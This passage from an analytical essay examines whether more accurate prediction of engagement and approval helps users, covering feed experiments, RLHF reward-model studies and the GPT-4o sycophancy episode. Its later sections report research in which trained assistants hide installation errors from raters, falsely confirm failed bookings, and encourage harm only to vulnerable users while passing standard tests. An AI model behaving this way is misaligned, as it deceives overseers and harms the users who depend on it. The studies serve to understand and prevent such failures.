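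X may have tested the link. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, said the reply predictor had been the largest source of infuriating posts. X then multiplied that predictor's influence by 15 for posts from friends, and Bier said this cut infuriating posts by an order of magnitude. If the predictions stayed the same, the change shows that different weights can fix much of the problem. But Bier gave no data, and fewer infuriating posts do not necessarily mean people liked their feeds better.

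### Experiments on X and Bluesky

Randomized experiments can show how a feed changes people, which a snapshot cannot. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned US users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and shifted users' political opinions in a conservative direction. This makes it harder to judge the feed by its users' values, because the feed may change the opinions they would use to judge it.

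On Bluesky, a smaller social network that lets outsiders build feeds, researchers could control the algorithm themselves. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes an experiment with 2,000 users over eight weeks around the 2024 US election. Each person received one of three feeds at random:

- An engagement-based feed showed the posts that its algorithm expected to get the most engagement.
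- A chronological feed showed the newest posts first.
- A "diversified extremity" feed reduced the influence of people who post a great deal, made toxic posts less likely to appear and made constructive ones more likely.

Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives 57.3% for political posts alone after the election. People with the engagement-based feed also came to believe their network was more hostile to the other party.

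They also misjudged attitudes to toxic posts, but the two accounts differ on how. Northwestern University writes that they underestimated how inappropriate others found such posts, while Kellogg Insight reports that they overestimated it. Kellogg Insight's version fits better with the explanation from William Brady, who led the study. He suggests that people saw others arguing with people who wrote toxic posts and took this as a sign of disapproval.

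After the election, people with the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement-based feed did. This is good evidence that another ranking rule can serve people at least as well as ranking by engagement. It doesn't show that accurate prediction was the problem, because the engagement-based feed did not significantly change how much its users posted, liked or shared. Its algorithm may have found posts that provoke a small group of very active users without predicting well what each participant would do. Bluesky's users also lean left, so the effects might differ on other platforms.

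### A better recommender at Netflix

Netflix regularly runs tests that come much closer to varying the quality of prediction. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) analyze one of these tests in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*. It covered 8.56 million subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix released during the test.

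With the improved recommender, people watched more in total and relied more on its recommendations. Their viewing shifted from the biggest hits toward moderately popular titles, with little change for the most obscure ones. Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which a recommender suggests hits when it can't predict what a person will like. A better recommender can identify a person's tastes from less data, so it suggests hits less often. Moderately popular titles benefit most because enough people like them, and enough people have watched them, for the improvement to matter.

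This pattern suggests better matching, and we would not expect it if the recommender had simply pushed everyone toward the same few shows people watch compulsively. But the argument that people are better served depends on revealed preference, since people in the model watch a recommended title only if they prefer it to doing something else.

Even within this model, more viewing can leave someone worse off. A title's appeal is its true value to the viewer, plus a bonus if it is recommended. Suppose the bonus is 1, going to bed is worth 0, and the viewer's favorite title is worth −0.5 tonight because they need sleep. The old recommender suggests a hit worth −2 to them, which has a total appeal of −1, so they go to bed. The improved recommender correctly identifies their favorite and suggests it. Its total appeal is 0.5, so they watch it. They are better off if the bonus represents time saved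 on searching, but 0.5 worse off if it is only a nudge.

Both recommenders in this example assume that people should watch the title they like best. Total viewing can't show whether that assumption fails often enough to matter.

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimate the effect of larger changes in quality. They fitted a model of viewing choices to data on two million US Netflix subscribers and used it to simulate other recommenders. Going back to the type of algorithm Netflix used about ten years earlier would reduce viewing by 4%. Recommending the same popular titles to everyone would reduce it by 12%, and recommending titles at random by 16%. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the results of a randomized experiment that changed which kinds of titles people saw.

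These figures measure viewing, whereas economists usually measure the benefit to customers as consumer surplus, the most that people would pay for something minus what they do pay. Netflix subscribers pay nothing extra for each title, so their viewing choices don't reveal a surplus in money. Zielnicki and colleagues cite studies of Google News, YouTube, Spotify and other services in which personalization increased consumption, but they decline to make precise claims about what recommendations are worth to users. More consumption means more surplus only if what people consume is worth their time, which is in question here.

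There is still reason to think many subscribers benefit. Zielnicki and colleagues note that viewing and variety correlate strongly with long-term satisfaction and with whether people keep their subscriptions. Deciding whether to keep paying each month is probably more deliberate than starting another episode. In Khambatta and colleagues' experiment, people also said they would pay more with personalized recommendations than with random ones.

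### Prediction against none, and better prediction against worse

These studies make four different kinds of comparison, and only the first kind tests whether better prediction does harm:

| Comparison | Studies |
|---|---|
| A better recommender with a worse one | Aridor and colleagues; Zielnicki and colleagues (simulated) |
| Prediction with no prediction | The Twitter study; Gauthier and colleagues; the Bluesky experiment; Khambatta and colleagues (random articles) |
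| Similar predictors with different links | Agan and colleagues (laboratory); Khambatta and colleagues (actual and ideal wants) |
| No controlled change to the algorithm | Agan and colleagues (Facebook); Epstein and colleagues |

Comparing prediction with no prediction still gives some evidence about what better prediction would do. In the earlier calculation for direct scoring, the sign of the covariance between behavior and value determines whether removing noise from the predictions helps or harms. A system whose predictions were pure noise would rank items in random order. So if ranking by predicted behavior serves people better than a random order, the covariance is positive, and reducing the noise should serve them even better.

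By this reasoning, participants in the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues would have felt even better off if the predictions of what they actually wanted to read had been more accurate. If we treat a chronological feed as roughly random, Twitter users would have gained slightly overall from better predictions, but they would have wanted the political tweets they saw even less.

This extrapolation can fail. It assumes that better predictions only remove noise and that the relationship between behavior and value stays the same as the system finds more engaging content. In the two-selves model, the second assumption is false for some feeds.

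The field evidence supports the claim that engagement is a flawed measure of what people value, especially for political content. But none of these studies shows that a more accurate predictor left people worse off by their own judgment. A platform could test this without building anything new. Netflix already keeps some subscribers on an older recommender for weeks at a time, and it could ask both them and subscribers on the newer one whether their time was well spent.

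## More accurate reward models and the language models they train

Developers can run the comparison that is missing for feeds by training the same language model with reward models of different accuracy and seeing which version gives the best answers. Several teams have done this since 2024, and the most accurate reward model often did not produce the best language model. In most of these experiments, however, a wrong link between judgments and values could not have been the cause.

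### From pairs of answers to a trained model

Training by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has two steps. In the first, raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. The reward model scores each answer, and the usual formula converts the difference between the two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other. Bradley and Terry published this formula in 1952, and it is the two-option Boltzmann formula with β = 1.

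Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the quantity that the fitting minimizes. For each pair, it is

loss = log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.5 and answer B a score of 0.5. It then predicts that raters choose A 73% of the time. The loss is 0.31 if a rater chooses A and 1.31 if a rater chooses B. If three out of four raters choose A, the average loss is lowest when A scores about 1.10 more than B, because the model then predicts that raters choose A 75% of the time.

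In the second step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The algorithm tries to maximize

average score − λ · (KL divergence from the original language model)

where λ sets how strongly the training discourages large changes. A simpler method, best-of-N sampling, skips this step. The unchanged language model writes N answers, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

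The accuracy of a reward model measures how well it predicts raters' preferences. It is the share of test pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the answer that raters preferred. Using accuracy to judge how well the model recognizes better answers assumes that raters tend to choose the better answer, and do so more reliably when the difference is larger. This assumption fails when raters reward flattery. Accuracy measures only errors in predicting the raters' labels, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) distinguishes from labels that do not match what people actually want.

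A more accurate reward model can produce a worse language model for at least three reasons:

| Cause | What goes wrong | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong link | Raters' choices do not show which answer is better for users | Asking raters something else, or combining their choices differently |
| Flat training signal | The ranking is right, but likely answers get almost the same score | Spreading out the scores, or training for longer |
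| Shift away from the data | The scores are right for the answers raters saw, but not for those the language model learns to write | Comparisons of the new answers |

### The accuracy paradox

In an early study, *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained three sizes of T5, an older language model, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. They trained these reward models for between a few steps and several thousand, which gave accuracies of 49–69% for relevance, 64–77% for factuality and 44–70% for completeness. For all three qualities and all three sizes of T5, a moderately accurate reward model produced the best language model.

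The evidence has two weaknesses. The three other reward models that judged the answers had accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, barely higher than those of the best reward models in the experiment, so some of the apparent paradox may come from the judges' mistakes. The researchers also picked the best runs from many combinations of accuracy and training time, and the best of many noisy runs can fall in the middle of the range by chance.

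Chen and colleagues suggest that highly accurate reward models cause overfitting, but the reward models' scores show no common pattern across the three qualities tested. Compared with the most accurate reward model, the one that trained the best language model gave higher and more variable scores for relevance, higher and less variable scores for factuality, and lower and more variable scores for completeness. The judges scored the same three qualities as the reward models, so the experiment could not have shown a gap between those qualities and what readers want.

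### Correct rankings with scores too close together

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identifies one reason why accuracy is not enough. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but the speed of training depends on how far apart they are. Reward variance measures this spread across the answers that the language model is likely to write.

Suppose that a language model gives an excellent, a decent or a weak answer to a prompt, each a third of the time, and almost never writes gibberish. Two reward models score these answers:

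| | Excellent | Decent | Weak | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | −1 |
| Flat reward model | 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | −1 |
| Steep reward model | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |

The flat reward model orders all six pairs correctly. The steep one reverses the decent and weak answers, so its accuracy is 83%. Training raises the probability of an answer in proportion to how far its score is above the current average. The excellent answer's score is 0.01 above average with the flat model and 0.83 above with the steep one. If each answer has its own adjustable parameter, the true average value at first rises 70 times as fast with the steep model. Stretching both sets of scores to the same range would not change this, because both already run from −1 to 1.

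Razin and colleagues prove that the time training takes to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. They also prove that, for any starting language model, some perfectly accurate reward model makes training arbitrarily slow, while some almost completely inaccurate one makes it fast. The inaccurate one can get nearly every pair wrong as long as it scores one good answer far above the rest. This proof assumes that each answer has its own parameter, which is not true of real language models. At almost every level of accuracy, some reward models work well and others badly, so the theorem does not imply that accuracy is harmful.

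The best reward model also depends on the language model. The flat reward model in the example separates gibberish sharply from everything else, so it would work well for a language model that often wrote gibberish.

A public reward model called ArmoRM stood in for people's true preferences. The researchers used its judgments to train five reward models, and then used each one to train Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. They made a sixth, perfectly accurate reward model by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. The language model improved much more slowly with this one than with the other five, which correctly ranked only 59–66% of pairs of the language model's answers. During the first couple of passes through the data, a less accurate reward model also gave better results than ArmoRM's original scores.

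After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy. A combination of the two had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. The correlation with accuracy was negative partly because a reward model with high accuracy and low reward variance was deliberately included. With longer training, the gains from the less accurate reward models leveled off sooner and could reverse.

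ArmoRM provided both the labels and the measure of success, so the link was correct by design. The slow training is purely an optimization effect and disappears in best-of-N sampling, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. When choosing between a decent answer and a weak one, the flat reward model picks the decent one, but the steep reward model does not.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that training can go wrong even when the reward is exact. In its example, the language model starts out twice as likely to give a certain good answer as the best one. As training moves probability away from worthless answers, the best answer becomes exponentially rare while the average reward keeps rising.

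### Answers unlike those that raters compared

Training changes what the language model writes, so the reward model ends up scoring answers unlike those it learned from. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) limits how much damage this can do. The limit depends on the reward model's error on its training data and on how far the language model has moved away from those data. A standard inequality gives a limit of this kind:

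|average score − true average value| ≤ √(C · E)

E is the average squared error of the scores on the training data. To calculate C, we divide each answer's probability under the language model by its probability in the data, square the result, and average over the data. C is 1 if the two probabilities match for every answer, and it grows when the language model favors answers that are rare in the data. A low E therefore guarantees accurate scores after training only if C is small enough.

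For example, suppose one in 10,000 answers in the data contains invented citations. The reward model scores these answers 1, although their true value is −1. All other answers are worth roughly 0, and the reward model scores them correctly. It misjudges only about one test pair in 5,000, and E is 0.0004. But if the language model learns to write only answers with invented citations, C is 10,000. The limit is √4 = 2, which is how much the reward model overrates these answers.

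Whether this happens depends on λ. The language model that maximizes the training objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

(original probability) · exp(score/λ)

If invented citations are as common in the original language model's answers as in the data, they appear in 1.5% of the trained model's answers when λ = 0.2, but in more than 99.99% when λ = 0.05. A reward model that misranked a tenth of the ordinary pairs but recognized invented citations would be much less accurate, but it would produce a much better language model. The link is correct here too, since raters who saw more of these answers would mark them down.

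Answer length is a more familiar case. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a reward model may learn that length predicts what raters prefer. The language model may then write answers longer than any the raters compared, and at those lengths the correlation may no longer hold.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. The models' accuracies differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on three benchmarks. The researchers used each to train the same language model. The reward scores rose steadily in both cases, but the quality of the language model's answers improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

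The reasons behind their choices differed more. Among RRM-32B's correct choices, 37–62% came with reasons that did not match a reference explanation, compared with 20–40% for Qwen3-14B. In an example from the paper, someone says their presentation went terribly. One answer is sympathetic and has a bulleted list, and the other is clinical. A reward model correctly chooses the first, but gives the list as its reason. This mistake is harmless as long as sympathy and lists occur together, but a language model trained on the reward model's scores can learn to write lists without sympathy.

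The two reward models may differ in other ways, so this comparison alone does not show that the reasons were the cause. Experiments that change how a reward model is trained provide better evidence. Lai and colleagues rewarded theirs only when both the choice and the reason were right. In the smaller of two model sizes, this hardly changed accuracy but made wrong reasons less common. The new reward models also consistently produced better language models than reward models trained on choices alone. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, used a similar method with human raters' reasons and reported a 7% improvement in creative writing.

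### Do benchmark scores predict results?

Developers often choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark. How informative this score is depends on how they use the reward model. Malik and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of which have one right answer among four. They used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers in tests that included mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. Benchmark scores correlated with the results at 0.87.

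The scores predicted training results less well. Among 17 reward models, the benchmark identified the poor ones, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good language models. Results fell sharply when the reward model and the language model came from different base models, or when the reward model had learned from different kinds of prompts. A developer who simply chose the highest-scoring reward model could therefore get no improvement.

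Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found a similar difference in an artificial setting. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels reversed, and treated each in turn as people's true preferences. The rank correlation between the other models' accuracy and the quality of the results was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for training. Reward models of similar accuracy could still lead to quite different results.

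These correlations are positive, so better prediction usually helped. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) also found that better reward models produced better-aligned language models. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which trains AI agents to handle private information appropriately, training with a reward model whose accuracy was close to chance made the language model worse.

An average score can also hide a serious fault. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes reward models trained further on a narrow set of harmful examples. In 86–97% of new test pairs, they scored harmful advice above good advice. Yet they lost less than 5.5 points on a standard benchmark and still beat an unmodified reward model from another family. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a reward model with a higher benchmark score did not necessarily produce a better chat model, and that how easily the language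 model could exploit the reward model's faults mattered more.

### Reward models for individual users

Accuracy has been an even weaker guide for reward models that try to capture one person's preferences. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested reward models that guide a language model's writing word by word. They had the language model write titles for researchers' abstracts and scored each title by how many words it shared with the researcher's own. With the largest language model they tested, reward models whose accuracies differed by 20 percentage points led to nearly identical scores, from 45.9 to 46.0. Showing the language model similar examples of the researcher's earlier work gave a higher score, 48.9.

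The likely cause is that the reward models were trained on complete texts but used to score unfinished ones. One of them gave the titles it had guided higher scores than unguided ones 99.9% of the time, which shows that judging a system by the scores it was built to maximize is misleading.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark meant to better predict how reward models perform when used for sampling or training. Each prompt comes with two good answers, only one of which covers what a particular user wanted. The best reward model chose correctly 75.94% of the time in its strongest subject area. The benchmark's ranking of reward models correlated at 0.26 with their ranking in best-of-16 sampling and at 0.37 with their ranking in training. Earlier benchmarks reached at most 0.14.

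Ma and colleagues call their benchmark a faithful predictor, but these correlations cover only six reward models. With so few, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. The researchers measured each reward model's accuracy precisely, but that does not make up for the small number of models.

General reward models can also fail when a particular user doesn't want what most raters like. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) compared general reward models with a personalized model that ranked drafts for each user. As the number of drafts to choose from rose from 1 to 64, the drafts that one general reward model selected on a set of scholarly texts became less like the user's own writing. The personalized model's selections became more like the user's writing on all nine datasets. The differences were small.

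### When raters differ for hidden reasons

A similar problem arises whenever developers pool judgments from people with different needs. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects judgments but is not an input to the reward model. In their example, most users of a chatbot for college applicants come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training the chatbot with a reward model trained on all users' feedback makes it mention the grant less, which slightly helps most users but badly hurts those who need the money.

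To add some numbers, suppose that 80% of users lose 1 from reading about the grant and 20% gain 10. Mentioning it to everyone is worth 1.2 on average. The table compares three reward models, assuming that the system mentions the grant whenever it expects the user to want this, and tosses a coin when the forecast is 50%:

| Reward model | Forecast of users who prefer no mention | Average value |
|---|---|---|
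| Uninformative | 50% | 0.6 |
| Correct for users as a whole | 80% | 0 |
| Correct for each income group | 100% of high-income, 0% of low-income | 2 |

The second reward model predicts more accurately than the first but leads to worse decisions. The link causes this because it treats the share of people who prefer an answer as a measure of how much good the answer does. If raters instead said how much each answer was worth to them, a reward model that still ignored income would score the grant at 1.2, and the language model trained on it would mention the grant to everyone. Improving prediction further can also repair the damage, as the third reward model shows.

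Asking for amounts has risks too. People may exaggerate, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Whether the 80% should outvote the 20% is partly a question of fairness, which no reward model can settle.

They also prove that if raters compare all pairs of answers equally often, the standard method trains a reward model on such data to rank the answers by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons each answer wins. Suppose 51 raters rank three answers A, B, C, and 49 rank them B, C, A. Answer A wins 51% of its comparisons. Answer B wins 49% against A and 100% against C, for an average of 74.5%. The reward model therefore gives B the highest score, although most raters prefer A to B.

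Raters can exploit this. If the 51 supporters of A falsely rank C above B, B's average falls to 49%, C's rises to 50%, and A comes first with 51%. No method that uses only comparisons can always recover each answer's average value. However, if the hidden differences act like the same random noise for every answer, the standard method usually ranks answers correctly.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested for this problem on a public dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They used prompts designed to trick chatbots to check how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one. This happened 52.4% of the time for a reward model trained only on helpfulness judgments, 3.7% for one trained only on harmlessness judgments, and 25.1% for one trained on both.

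They then fitted a model that predicts a range of possible values for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that raters judged by different standards. The model favored the harmful answer 32.1% of the time when it ranked answers by the average of this range, and 13.4% of the time when it ranked them by nearly the worst value. Accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at 66.2%.

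This is close to the cleanest test of whether the link is at fault, because it kept the same fitted model and changed only the rule for turning that model's predictions into scores. The test covered only how the model scored existing answers, and the researchers did not train a language model with either rule.

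## Chat assistants trained on user approval

Developers can also train a chat assistant on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give its answers. This costs less than paying raters, but it assumes that users approve of what is good for them. In April 2025, OpenAI gave this kind of feedback a larger role in training ChatGPT and withdrew the new version within days.

### The GPT-4o update

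GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI trained it with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to the model combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

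Before the launch, the new version mostly did well on standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but no launch test measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the users' approval and released the update.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

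OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's later account attributes it to a combination of changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback probably made the problem worse, because it sometimes favors agreeable answers.

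The A/B tests were unlikely to catch the problem because they measured thumbs-up ratings, usage and preferences between answers. A model trained to win approval should do well on all of these whether or not it helps people.

The episode is good evidence that approval can be a faulty measure of what helps users, but much weaker evidence that better *prediction* of approval did the harm. The new signal probably gave the training process more information about what users approve of, but neither account gives figures on how accurately the old or new system predicted their ratings. Adding the signal also reduced the influence of the others, which may have been enough to cause the harm by itself, as with replies on X. The rollback reversed all the changes at once, so it doesn't help distinguish between these explanations.

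### How much people prefer agreement

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked how strongly human judgments favor agreement. In three public datasets, they compared the answers that people preferred with the ones they rejected:

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 24.9% |
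| Chatbot Arena (volunteer users) | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 14.3% |

In the remaining pairs, the answers were equally agreeable. The preference for agreement was modest, and often strongest when the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap between the two columns was 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. How well approval tracks good answers therefore depends on who gives it and what they think they are judging.

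Developers also use language models as judges, and a judge's instructions can create the same problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small language model with judges that were told either to emphasize a value, such as supportiveness, or to favor its opposite. For all twenty values, the model agreed inappropriately more often when the judge emphasized the value (39.9% on average) than when it favored the opposite (36.9%). This comparison isolates the effect of what the judge rewards, but the researchers had picked these values because they were likely to encourage agreement, and values picked at random had mixed effects.

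### When raters see only part of what happened

People may also approve of a bad result because they can't see what went wrong. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that installs software while the rater sees only a log. The assistant can hide error messages during the installation.

Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6, doing nothing 0, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6. If the installation is missing from the log, the rater thinks it equally likely that the assistant hid a failure or never tried. The rater therefore values such a log at −3 on average.

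| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 1.5 |
| Does nothing | 0 | −3 |

A reward model that predicted the rater's choices perfectly would train the assistant to hide errors, which has a true value of 0. With a useless reward model, the assistant would pick at random and average a true value of 0.17. The perfect model would stop favoring hidden errors only if the rater put the probability of a hidden failure above 5/6.

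Lang and colleagues prove that when training on such judgments leads to a worse policy than the best one, the assistant must be engaging in what they call deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. Deceptive inflation means making raters overestimate its results by more than they would under the best policy. Overjustification means giving up something of value so that raters underestimate its results by less. For example, some installations leave no message when they succeed. If raters take the missing message to mean that the assistant did nothing, it learns to print a long log that nobody wants to read. The proof assumes that each state of the world always looks the same to the rater, and that raters follow the Boltzmann formula using what they believe happened.

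A better human model can help. If it correctly describes what the rater thinks may have happened when a log is empty, the learner can treat the rating as an average over those possibilities instead of as the value of what did happen. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated raters in four versions of the two examples. The standard method learned the wrong action in all four, while the method that modeled the rater's beliefs learned the best action in three.

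In the fourth case, the assistant still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error, so the learner can infer only the average value of the two kinds of success from the ratings. It can greatly overvalue the kind in which an error would have been hidden and still match every rating. One of the three repaired cases had a similar ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute its good result to luck.

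Where there is no such ambiguity, they prove that a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. But developers would still have to find out what raters believe, which can differ from person to person.

### Learning which users to mislead

Hidden errors also appear in one of the four settings that Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used to study training on user approval. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each setting, a harmful answer could earn more approval than an honest one:

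- **Booking:** The user wants to book something, such as a flight. The booking tool returns an error that the user can't see.
- **Therapy:** The user wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approves of encouragement.
- **Advice:** The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they do, they have a good experience and rate the assistant's later answers more highly.
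- **Politics:** The user's question reveals their opinion, and they approve of agreement.

After a few rounds of training, the assistant behaved harmfully in all four. It told users that failed bookings had gone through, or tried to talk them out of booking. It encouraged drug use, left out the risks of harmful choices and agreed with extreme political opinions. Models from another family, Gemma 2, also learned to behave this way.

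The simulated ratings rewarded harm by design, so these results mainly show that the model's earlier safety training did not prevent it from learning harmful behavior. The more surprising result came from a version of the therapy setting in which most users approved of good advice. The rest approved of harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the assistant. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the assistant learned to encourage them harmfully while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

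The researchers then gave the trained assistant two conversations that differed only in the user's character traits. It responded appropriately to the independent user and harmfully to the vulnerable one. This also happened when the descriptions distinguished the groups by something other than gullibility.

Better knowledge of users can make an assistant trained on approval do harm. Suppose that 2% of users are vulnerable and rate encouragement at 1 and honest advice at −1, and that everyone else does the reverse. An assistant that can't tell the two groups apart earns the most approval, 0.96 on average, by being honest with everyone. An assistant that can tell them apart earns 1 by giving the vulnerable users encouragement instead of honest advice.

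Now suppose the assistant notices a clue that appears in 90% of vulnerable users and 5% of others. Only 27% of users with the clue are vulnerable, so honesty still earns more approval. But if a better model of users lowers the 5% to 0.5%, then 79% of them are vulnerable, and the assistant earns more approval by encouraging everyone with the clue. It now predicts approval better, but gives about 2.3% of users harmful advice that nobody got before.

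Training on paid raters' judgments carries less of this risk, because the assistant usually knows nothing about the rater. As Williams and colleagues point out, it can then learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing standard safety data into the training did little to reduce harmful behavior in the therapy setting, even when that data made up 75% of the total. Having another language model filter out harmful conversations before training often helped, but none of the four versions they tried worked reliably. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant learned to discourage people from booking instead. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the assistant learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained.

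Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after training, and none when only 2% of users were vulnerable. Adding safety data improved the scores but did not fix the harmful behavior in the therapy setting. The assistant's written reasoning was also an unreliable warning, because the assistant almost always used it to justify harmful answers as good for the user.

The experiments did not involve real users. Williams and colleagues note that a study with real users would be expensive and could be unethical. Their experiments show that training can produce this kind of targeting, but they don't measure how often it happens in commercial assistants.

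### Profiles and long conversations

Commercial assistants often learn about individuals through memory, which saves details from earlier conversations and adds them to later ones. This can change a model's answers without further training. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect using real conversations from 38 students who used a chatbot for two weeks.

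The researchers then asked five models for advice about ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The table shows how often answers were sycophantic without any context, and the change in percentage points when the model had either the student's conversations or a memory profile distilled from them.

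| Model | No context | With conversations | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

More accurate knowledge of the user does not explain these increases. Students rated how well two of the models understood their personality, and better understanding did not significantly affect sycophancy. Conversations that contained nothing about the student also raised sycophancy, by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalize, which may explain part of their larger effect.

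Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini explained political issues in ways that matched students' views more closely when the models had inferred the students' politics more accurately. Students rated the match on a four-point scale. Access to a student's conversations made no significant difference by itself, but for each additional point of accuracy, on a five-point scale, the match was 0.20 points higher for Claude and 0.12 for GPT. This is a correlation, and some people may want explanations that reflect their views. But a model that understands people better may serve them worse if they want a neutral explanation.

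Bhattacharjee and colleagues used invented users to compare correct profiles with incorrect ones. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages that invited agreement, each written for a particular person. A one-paragraph profile of that person increased inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. The effect ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference, but it was also less relevant to the message, so this does not isolate the effect of accuracy.

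A long conversation about science, mathematics and coding lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.5 points, whereas Jain and colleagues found that impersonal conversations increased it. Placing a long conversation between the profile and the message also weakened the profile's effect.

### When memory keeps the mistake and loses the correction

A memory system can increase sycophancy because it leaves out parts of the conversation. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then asked a model a related question. They counted how often the model switched from the right answer to the one the user's mistake suggested. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time with the full conversation and 18.1–41.2% of the time with notes from one of three commercial memory systems. On science and medical questions,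 the rate rose from 1.1% to 2.6–3.7%.

Bensal and colleagues trace much of the difference to notes that record the user's claims but omit the assistant's corrections. Including the assistant's side of the conversation, or storing a summary of the whole exchange, substantially reduced sycophancy without making the system worse at recalling facts. Knowing too much about the user can't explain the difference, because the full conversation contains more information about the user than the notes do.

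The notes also helped when the user was right. With them, models that had first given the wrong answer switched to the correct one 72–87% of the time on moral questions and 38–43% of the time on scientific ones.

### Keeping the benefits of personalization

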